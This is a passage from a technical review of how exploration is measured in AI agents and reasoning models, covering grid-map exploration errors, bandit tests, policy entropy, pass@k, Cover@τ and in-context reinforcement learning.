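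Consider a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5. The agent started on square 3, stepped to 4, went back, and has just entered square 2 for the first time. It has found no tasks, so it should explore, and its useful destinations are squares 1 and 5. It then makes these six moves, a path that Park and colleagues use as an example:

| Move | Brings the agent closer to | Stale score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
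| 2 to 3 | Square 5 | 0 | No |
| 3 to 4 | Square 5 | 0 | No |
| 4 to 3 | Square 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 to 2 | Square 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 to 3 | Square 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 to 4 | Square 5 | 3 | Yes |

On the fifth move, the agent crosses between squares 2 and 3 for the third time and visits square 3 for the third time, so the score rises by two. On the sixth, it crosses between 3 and 4 for the third time. The *exploration error* is the share of errors among the moves where exploring was required or allowed, which is 2/6, or 0.33, over this stretch. The *exploitation error* is the same share for moves where exploiting was required or allowed. If the agent could reasonably have either explored or exploited, an error counts towards both measures.

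The rule is lenient. It did not count an error when the agent in the corridor turned back at square 4, even though an unvisited square was one step away. As written, the formula also never counts entering an unvisited square as an error, even if the goal is pending and the agent walks away from it. The measure therefore detects aimless repetition better than it detects unnecessary exploration.

### What the errors revealed

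Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on maps that varied in layout and in the number of tasks. Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. A linear fit of success against the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.947), compared with 0.6% for exploitation error.

Exploitation may still be important in general. An agent on these maps has to find the necessary tasks before it can complete them, and one that finds few has few chances to make exploitation errors. The errors and success rates also come from the same runs. An agent that gets stuck keeps making errors until it runs out of moves, so the link between errors and success partly reflects what happens in failed runs.

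Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map but explored differently. They spent similar shares of their moves on exploration until about halfway through, after which Gemini explored more. Claude tended to stay on squares it knew when heading for a goal, even when an equally short route led through unvisited ones. Taking the unfamiliar route would give the agent new information without adding moves. That information could be useful if the agent still had other tasks to find, but it would not help if reaching the goal ended the run.

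A further experiment suggests that many exploration errors were failures to keep track of the map. A model trying to reach new squares may revisit old ones because it has lost track of which are new. In the experiment, a simple program gave the models a summary of visited squares, unvisited neighbouring squares and pending tasks. The summary used only observations the models had already received. GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%.

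In the main experiments, tasks had random names such as "B4KD", so the models could not use general knowledge to guess how the tasks were connected. Park and colleagues then made four maps about cooking pasta and ran them with random names and with meaningful ones, such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta":

| Model | Names | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Random | 15% | 0.284 | 0.017 |
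| GPT-4.1 | Meaningful | 45% | 0.177 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Random | 25% | 0.181 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Meaningful | 25% | 0.241 | 0.015 |

Meaningful names helped GPT-4.1 explore and succeed. With them, Gemini's exploration error rose and its exploitation error fell, but its success rate did not change. These differences are uncertain because each prompt was tested on four maps with five runs per map, but they suggest that a result with random names may not carry over to tasks with familiar ones. Park and colleagues note the same limitation. Practical tasks usually let an agent use what it already knows, and the maps in their study deliberately prevent this.

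They also warn against ranking models by the error rates alone. An agent's path determines how often it faces each situation, so two agents on the same map may get different numbers of chances to make each kind of error. Even two runs of the same agent can diverge after a few moves.

### Testing each skill separately

An evaluator can test exploration and exploitation separately instead of dividing up a single run. To test exploitation, the evaluator gives the agent the information and asks for the best choice. To test exploration, the evaluator lets the agent gather information or suggest options, then has something else use them.

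Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, did both with bandits. In the exploitation test, a model received a complete history for five buttons and had to name the one with the highest average reward. GPT-5-mini was always right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse, especially when the history was long or the best two averages were close. GPT-4 had failed the hundred-round button task when its prompt contained the raw history, and some of that apparent failure to explore could have been a failure to work out which button was doing best.

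Exploitation was harder when the best button depended on the circumstances. In one version, the model saw descriptions of a room and its contents and had to choose a suitable action based on past rewards. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, chose correctly about 70% of the time even though the true relationship was not linear. Every model, including GPT-5.2, did worse, as did versions with summaries or a tool for running code.

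To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a few promising options from a very large set. A fixed UCB algorithm then chose among the suggestions for 1,000 rounds, so the model's ability to exploit could not affect the result. In a film-recommendation task with ten suggestions, Mistral-7B's list earned 735 points and Qwen-2.5's earned 672, compared with 570 for a random list.

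This probably does not measure exploration in the sense of seeking information. The models made their suggestions without seeing any rewards, so they could do well just by knowing which films people tend to like. In a related task, GPT-4o suggested titles for research papers after reading their abstracts, and each suggestion earned a reward based on its similarity to the real title. Across six areas of physics, the algorithm earned an average of 0.74 per round when it had five suggestions to choose from. It earned almost as much, 0.70, with a single suggestion, which left it nothing to choose between and nothing to learn.

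### Letting another agent use the findings

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. The agents had no task to complete and up to 100 steps to learn about the world by interacting with it. Each agent then wrote a summary of its findings, which a second agent, the executor, used to attempt the tasks. The executor was always the same model, Qwen3-4B, so differences in its success had to come from the summaries.

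They also measured *checkpoint coverage*, the share of a list of discoverable facts that the agent had found. A program builds the list from the software that runs the world, including places, objects and possible actions, such as opening a particular drawer. Another program checks the agent's record for evidence of each fact, so no language model is needed to judge the result. Checkpoint coverage differs from ordinary state coverage because walking past a drawer does not count as finding out that it opens.

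The table shows averages over the three worlds. "Task-trained" models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. The last column gives the change in the executor's success rate compared with having no summary.

| Explorer | Checkpoint coverage | Change in executor's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-trained | 12.6% | −1.2 |
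| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, task-trained | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task training reduced the checkpoint coverage of both Qwen models, partly because they often stopped early. The task-trained Qwen2.5-7B used only about 7 to 12 of its 100 steps, depending on the world, and one task-trained model ended a session after a single step. These models had been trained to pursue a given goal, which may not have prepared them to act without one. The drop in coverage shows that they explored less when asked to explore, but they may not have lost the ability.

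Thorough exploration helped the executor, while shallow exploration slightly harmed it. Ye and colleagues suggest that incomplete or repetitive findings distract the executor. But among the weaker explorers, checkpoint coverage did not predict how useful the summary was. Task training lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage by almost ten points but made its summaries less harmful. The executor's success depends on both what the explorer found and how well it wrote up those findings.

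Ye and colleagues also used checkpoint coverage as a reward, with one exploration run for every five task runs. Without a separate exploration phase, the Qwen3-4B model trained this way completed 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% for the model trained only on tasks. With an exploration phase, the figures were 79.5% and 73.5%. After a model has trained on checkpoint coverage, high coverage is weak evidence that it explores well in general, because it may have learned what kinds of facts are on the list. Task success is better evidence, since completing the tasks requires using the information.

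### What each method assumes

The methods require different things of the evaluator, and different influences can distort their results:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What else can affect the exploration result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration gap (Grams and colleagues) | A perfect planner and the highest possible return | Lucky or unlucky observations |
| Exploration error (Park and colleagues) | The map, the task requirements and the agent's moves | How well the agent remembers the map |
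| Suggested options (Harris and Slivkins) | Known rewards for a large set of options, and a fixed algorithm to choose among them | What the model already knows about the options |
| Checkpoint coverage and a fixed executor (Ye and colleagues) | A list of discoverable facts and a second agent | How the explorer interprets its instructions and writes its summary |

The choice of method can change how well an agent appears to explore. By the last episode, the random walk had about the same exploration gap as GPT-4o, but it would make many exploration errors on Park and colleagues' maps because it keeps returning to the same squares. A script that always walks to the nearest unvisited square would make no exploration errors. With enough episodes, it could also reduce the exploration gap to zero, since it would eventually find every ball.

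The script would do this without using anything it learned about where the rewards tend to be. Grams and colleagues place the balls on their grids at random, so an agent can't use what it finds in one room to predict what is in the next. They suggest building environments with underlying rules. If the most valuable balls were always behind doors of one colour, for example, an agent that noticed the pattern could find them sooner than the script.

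## Entropy and pass@k in the training of reasoning models

Training that rewards only task success can make an agent explore less, as Ye and colleagues found in their text-based worlds. Researchers disagree about whether something similar happens to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long solutions to math and programming problems. They rely mostly on two measures. Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

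### How reasoning models learn

Developers often train these models on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a checker that gives an answer a score of 1 if the final result is exactly right and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, the training program converts each answer's score into an *advantage* relative to its group:

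advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The sign of the advantage determines whether an answer's tokens become more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. If four answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, but only if the model samples it. If the model solves a problem with probability 1%, only 7.7% of groups contain a correct answer, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do.

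Exploration in this setting means producing correct but unlikely solutions, so that training can make them likely. It doesn't have to involve seeking information, because the model samples its answers the same way whether or not they will be used for training. The variety in those answers serves the designer's purpose, as do the random actions of an epsilon-greedy agent.

### Entropy collapse

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual formula for the entropy of one next-token choice:

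H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the model's vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.06 nats when one has probability 0.99. A model's *policy entropy* is the average of this entropy over all the tokens in its sampled answers.

The average entropy usually comes from many near-certain tokens and a few uncertain ones. If a model is certain of 900 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and evenly split between two options at each of the other 100, the average is only 0.07 nats per token. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however".

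*Entropy collapse* is a large drop in policy entropy during training, to a very low level. Entropy falls when training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If training raises the probability of the likelier token to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If it instead raises the probability of the other token to 0.3, the entropy rises to 0.61 nats. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that through most of training, the model was mainly reinforced for what it already tended to write.

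They also found a simple relation between policy entropy H and a model's score R on test problems:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. The score rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. In experiments with eleven models from four families, Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training. The models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period.

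Cui and colleagues interpret this as the model giving up entropy to improve its performance, and no longer improving once its entropy runs out. However, the relation comes from runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, so it doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. Entropy and performance could both change as training goes on without one causing the other.

### Why entropy seems to measure exploration

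A model can learn a new solution only after sampling it, and a model with low entropy keeps sampling nearly the same answers. On this view, policy entropy shows how much the model is still exploring, and a collapse in entropy means that exploration has stopped. This must be true at zero entropy, because all the answers sampled for a problem are then identical, so they get equal scores and the model learns nothing from them.

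*Reasoning with Exploration* found that self-checking and rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher entropy gave more varied answers.

Interventions that slow the collapse can help too. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the few token updates that reduce entropy most. The *Recipe* guide to using them in the training library verl reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. Researchers can also change the *clipping* limits, which restrict how far a token's probability can move before the model samples new answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that suitable limits prevent collapse and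 improve pass@k.

The weak step in the argument is the one from varied answers to new correct solutions. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

H(answer) = H(correct or wrong) + p · H(answer, if correct) + (1 − p) · H(answer, if wrong)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The formula shows that a model can have high entropy because it makes many different mistakes. The entropy of correct answers is also ambiguous, because it includes both different strategies and different wordings of the same strategy. Yu and colleagues therefore group correct solutions by strategy, leave out those with invalid reasoning, and compute the *effective number of strategies*. This is the exponential of the entropy over strategies, so it equals 4 if the model uses four strategies equally often.

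Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a different remedy, which counts only the answers that pass the checker. Their *effective entropy* is

H_eff = −Σ r(o) · π(o) · ln π(o)

where π(o) is the probability of the complete answer o, and r(o) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table applies these measures to four invented models, each of which gives four answers with equal probability.

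| The four answers | Entropy of all answers | Effective entropy | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different mistakes | 1.39 | 0 | None |
| One correct strategy in four wordings | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Four correct strategies | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Two correct strategies and two mistakes | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2 |

The entropy of all answers is the same in every row. Effective entropy identifies the model that only makes mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish four strategies from four wordings. It also mixes diversity with success rate, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the logarithm of a correct solution's probability averages −50, which is plausible for a solution of several hundred tokens. Its effective entropy is 20 nats. If the success rate doubles and the relative frequencies of the correct solutions stay the same, effective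 entropy rises to about 39 nats, although the model has found no new solution.

Fu and colleagues added effective entropy to the training objective, which reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are still unlikely. For models of two sizes, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with GRPO, but pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed. They tested diversity separately by comparing equal numbers of correct answers from models trained with each method, on problems that both had solved. The model trained with effective entropy used more distinct strategies, which is better evidence of useful variety than a rise in any entropy measure.

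### Accuracy can rise without entropy falling, or fall without a collapse

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, adding an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, in which entropy collapsed. The curve that Cui and colleagues found therefore describes training without intervention to maintain entropy, rather than a general limit.

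Across seven benchmarks, Jin and colleagues found no consistent relation between entropy and average accuracy. The rank correlation ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions, and was mostly weak for mathematics. Entropy's correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59. Entropy may therefore tell us more about the range of problems a model sometimes solves than about its usual accuracy.

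Raising entropy can also do harm. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the clipping limits and found that mathematical performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew out of control. The paper attributes the harm from high entropy to very random policies rarely sampling a solution worth learning from.

Some models improve even when training rewards low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports better reasoning after training with negative entropy as the only reward, without checking any answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried similar rewards on several models and found that the gains often didn't last. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with only a small improvement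 in reasoning. An early rise in accuracy as entropy falls may therefore have little to do with finding better solutions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models with rewards chosen by coin flip, which contained no information about which answers were right. Clipping still lowered entropy. They conclude that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve a model. Some models did improve, but they argue that the change in entropy was not the cause.

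In the most direct comparison, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights on the same 8,000 problems, using six training methods for each size. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy, and higher entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better training. Clip-Cov left the smaller model with one of the lowest entropies but gave it the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, at 27.75%. KL-Cov preserved more entropy in that model but gave lower accuracy, although it ranked first for the larger model. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71.0% of one set of mathematics problems.

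Each combination was trained only once, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy on the same set of problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, also reports mixed results. Entropy stayed high in a run without Clip-Cov while accuracy fluctuated, and some low-entropy runs were productive.

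Yu and colleagues also found that, in all twelve trained models, average token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. The difference remained clear in ten of the models when the comparison used only problems with enough answers of both kinds, so it probably isn't just a result of models being less certain and less successful on harder problems. A model can therefore lose entropy simply by making fewer mistakes.

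The worry about lost diversity still has some basis. Yu and colleagues found that the effective number of correct strategies was lower after training in every model where they could measure it. They also found that models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though they call this association exploratory.

Policy entropy is an unreliable guide to exploration in physical tasks as well, because more random actions do not necessarily take a robot to new places. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained simulated robots with an objective based only on the best of M actions sampled from the policy. Policy entropy was higher with M above 1 than with M = 1 in six of seven tasks. In three tasks they also estimated state entropy, a measure of how varied the visited states are, and found no consistent gain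 over SAC and no consistent trend as M grew. For a four-legged robot, the estimate fell from 24.4 with M = 1 to 21.6 with M = 4, although its actions were more random. For a running robot, it rose from −11.3 to 8.4.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k avoids some of these problems because wrong answers and rewordings don't raise it. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

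pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 1 correct answer and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them leave out the correct one. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

The estimate from counting choices is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Estimating p as 1/10 and putting it into the first formula gives 0.41, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

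Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a model solves each of ten test problems with probability 0.1 before training. After training, it solves six of them with probability 0.8 each and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.48, but as k grows, its pass@k now approaches 0.6 instead of 1.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
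|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared *base models*, which had not yet received this training, with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

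Yue and colleagues found that, on a set of competition problems, a base model could solve nearly all the problems its trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't add fundamentally new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, however, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

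They also tested whether lower entropy explains the loss at large k by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness in sampling explains only part of the loss.

### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A program that picks one of these values at random has a pass@1 of 0.03 but a pass@64 of 0.89. The base model they tested reached a pass@k of 1 on this set with about 8,000 attempts.

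Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the models' solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in a school mathematics dataset. The base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So guessing can't explain the whole effect, but it could account for part of it on problems with few possible answers.

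Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ (tau). In the invented test above, the model before training has a Cover@0.2 of 0, because it solves every problem only 10% of the time. After training, the figure is 0.6. The two measures are closely related:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, from τ = 0 to 1

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 64, about 96% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@64 depends almost entirely on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally.

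The table shows some of their results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each method trained the model on some types of mathematics problem, and the tests used other types.

| Model | OMEGA: pass@1 | OMEGA: Cover@0.2 | OMEGA: Cover@0.8 | Integration: pass@1 | Integration: Cover@0.2 | Integration: Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
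| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |

Both trained models solved more problems than the untrained one at both thresholds. On the integration problems, GRPO reached a success rate of at least one fifth on more problems than KL-Cov did, but KL-Cov solved more of them reliably. On the probability problems, the untrained model led only at thresholds below 0.01, and its coverage had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025.

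Cover@τ removes lucky guesses, but it also removes real solutions that a model seldom produces. A solution that appears once in a hundred attempts is rarely useful to someone using the model, but it matters a lot for a study of exploration because training could still reinforce it. Reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, is slower but can distinguish real solutions from lucky guesses.

### Agents that use tools over several turns

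An agent that can search for information may need several turns to solve a problem, and extra attempts don't make up for having too few turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it has to look up the director's name before it can search for the person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes *pass@(k,T)*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use.

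The experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. One version of the model learned by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could not search on the mathematics problems, but had up to five rounds of searching on the others.

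| Type of problem | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not part of the training | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect from the one Yue and colleagues found. The trained agent did slightly worse with a single attempt (0.335 against 0.363), but it moved ahead after about four attempts and reached 0.81 against 0.77 at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do.

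The evidence for this is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. If each of these six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the agent gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time.

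On the same type of question, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent missed, and missed only one that the imitating agent solved. Its searches were also more varied. In 64 attempts, it tried an average of 45.5 different sequences of queries, compared with 14.7 for the imitating agent and 40.1 for the original model. Learning from its own attempts apparently preserved the variety of the original model's searches, while imitation removed much of it.

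Zhai and colleagues also tested an extra reward for retrieving sets of paragraphs that were new in the current training batch. This version gained four questions and lost three, so the exploration bonus did not widen the range of solved problems further.

Their explanation of the gains is close to that of Yue and colleagues. Both the original and the trained agent stopped benefiting from extra rounds after the second, so the trained agent had not learned to search for longer. It used the model's existing strategies but favoured those that more often led to a correct answer. The two papers disagree mainly about whether this shift counts as a new ability when it lets the agent solve a problem that the original never solved in 64 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model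 beyond what its base model can do.

### Diversity, latent ability and exploration

A base model can have higher policy entropy and a higher pass@256 than its trained version, even though it has learned nothing from its attempts. Its entropy measures how much its answers vary, and its pass@256 shows a latent ability to produce correct ones, but neither shows that training has discovered anything. To show that, an evaluator would have to find solutions that were extremely rare before training and common afterwards. Establishing that they were rare would take many samples from the base model. If 64 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 failed attempts, that limit falls to 0.3%.

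Cover@τ better shows how much of this latent ability training has made reliable. Cover@0.8 could rise because training discovered new solutions or because it made old ones more frequent, so interpreting a rise also requires a comparison with what the base model could already do.

Pass@k also can't detect whether a model learns from one attempt to the next, because the k attempts are independent. Suppose four strategies look equally promising for a problem and only one works. A model that picks a strategy at random each time has a 68% chance of succeeding within four attempts, while a model that remembers its failures and tries a different strategy each time always succeeds. Both models have a pass@4 of 0.68, because each attempt is sampled without access to the earlier ones.

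## Exploration that is copied or only stated

An agent that learns from one attempt to the next may have learned to do this by copying another learner. In some training methods, a network learns to predict actions from recorded histories, then acts on its own predictions in new tasks while its weights stay fixed. To judge whether such an agent explores, an evaluator needs to know what the recorded histories contained and how the agent behaves when its own history is unlike any of them.

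### Copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used whole training runs as examples. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it observed, did and earned, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. This method, *algorithm distillation*, minimises

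loss = −Σ ln P(a_t | h_t)

where a_t is the action the algorithm took at step t and h_t is the history up to that point.

The algorithm's policy improves over the course of a run. A transformer given only a few steps can at best infer the current policy, but one given several episodes can also learn how the policy improves. In a task where the agent had to find an invisible goal, the first signs of learning appeared when the input held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four.

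Laskin and colleagues also distilled UCB into a transformer on a bandit with ten options and 100 plays. The rewards favoured odd-numbered options 95% of the time during training and even-numbered options 95% of the time at test. The model still did nearly as well as UCB, whereas one that had only learned to prefer odd-numbered options would have failed. However, UCB tries every option at the start of a run, so the transformer had seen even-numbered options tried in every training example and did not need a new way of searching when the rewards changed.

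The copy can also learn faster than the original. Laskin and colleagues trained a model on only every tenth episode of an algorithm's training runs. The model copied how the algorithm improved, but needed less experience than the algorithm did to learn a new task.

### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) to predict the best action in a task from a history of actions and rewards in that task. The history can come from random play, but the action to predict comes from an expert that knows the task and doesn't need to explore, so DPT has no exploratory actions to imitate. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a general scheme in which one algorithm collects the history and another supplies the action to predict.

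Exploration arises because a short history is compatible with many tasks, which have different best actions. To minimise its loss, the network must give each action the probability that it is the best one, given the history. In the earlier example, machine A has won six of ten plays and machine B one of two. If all win rates were equally common in training, a perfectly trained network would give A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.38. An agent that draws its action from these probabilities behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. If the agent instead always takes the most probable action, it plays A, so whether it explores depends on how it chooses an action from the network's output.

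Lee and colleagues prove that the equivalence with Thompson sampling holds under several assumptions. The network must fit its training data perfectly. The actions in the training histories may depend on earlier observations but not on hidden facts about the task, a condition they call *compliance*. In tasks with many steps, the network's input must also include the actions it has already taken in the current episode. This makes it act on a single guess about the task for the whole episode, as Thompson sampling did when it succeeded in deep sea. The version in their experiments omits these actions from the input.

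In bandits with five options, DPT's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In another experiment, the options' rewards depended on features they shared, and the training histories came from a Thompson sampling agent that ignored those features. DPT learned to use those features and had much lower regret than that agent, so it can't simply have copied the agent's actions.

If the theory holds, DPT also has the same weaknesses as Thompson sampling. It ignores the horizon, and it never plays an option that is informative but can't be the best, because that option is never the correct answer in training.

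### When a copy counts as exploration

One position is that it doesn't matter where an agent got its rule. A UCB agent, for example, didn't invent its formula. If an agent responds correctly to every new history, its choices depend on what it has yet to learn, and that is enough to make them exploration. It can't be reciting memorised examples, because two machines that either win or lose can produce 4^50 (about 10^30) histories in 50 plays, so nearly every history it meets is new.

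The opposing view is that an agent that succeeds only on familiar kinds of task has learned a pattern. Even histories that seem new may resemble ones it saw in training. If only the number of wins and losses on each of two machines matters, there are 23,426 possible records after 50 plays. A large training set can include the common records, and the network can interpolate between them.

Both positions use unfamiliar tasks to test whether a DPT only learned a pattern, but failing such a task isn't conclusive. A DPT's training tasks act as its prior, and even an ideal Bayesian agent explores badly with a bad prior. An evaluator should therefore run an ideal agent with the same prior on the same task. If the ideal agent fails in the same way, the DPT's failure is not evidence that it only learned a pattern.

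Even a perfect copy of UCB or Thompson sampling responds only to uncertainty and not to the horizon, which is another problem for the first position.

### Evidence from unfamiliar tasks

Lee and colleagues found that DPT kept its low regret when rewards were more or less noisy than in training. DPT also found goals in places where there had never been a goal during training, and did so faster than a model trained by algorithm distillation.

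Yang and Chen (2025, *In-Context Curiosity*) found that this robustness depends on the training data. They trained one DPT on varied, exploratory histories and another on long histories that favoured the best option, then tested both on bandits with noisier rewards. They compared each with a variant trained to favour options whose average reward a second network predicted badly. As noise increased, DPT's regret rose faster than the variant's, especially after training on the histories that favoured the best option. Noise makes a bandit harder for any agent, so the difference between DPT and the variant is more informative than the rise in DPT's regret alone. The variant's advantage gradually shrank at still higher noise levels.

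A language model can copy a rule well enough to earn about the same reward and still apply it wrongly outside its training range. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models on UCB's choices in runs of 50 plays, with the calculation of every score written out. One of these models had about as little regret as UCB over 300 plays, but its errors in calculating the scores jumped at play 51, the first play beyond its training length. Another model, trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, made systematic arithmetic errors when given negative rewards and often ignored the scores it had just calculated.

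Chen and colleagues rewarded some models for matching UCB's choices without showing them the calculation. These models coped better with new kinds of reward but copied UCB less faithfully. One of them was the model whose version of the formula gave it no growing incentive to return to a neglected option. Good transfer to new tasks therefore doesn't show that a model has copied the part of the rule that prevents an agent from giving up on an option for good.

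Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Vintix II*. They trained a DPT with 928 million weights on 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and heating buildings, and tested it on 46 others. With longer histories, its actions became less varied, as they would under Thompson sampling. But those histories came from an expert, so a network that only imitated the actions in its input would have shown the same change.

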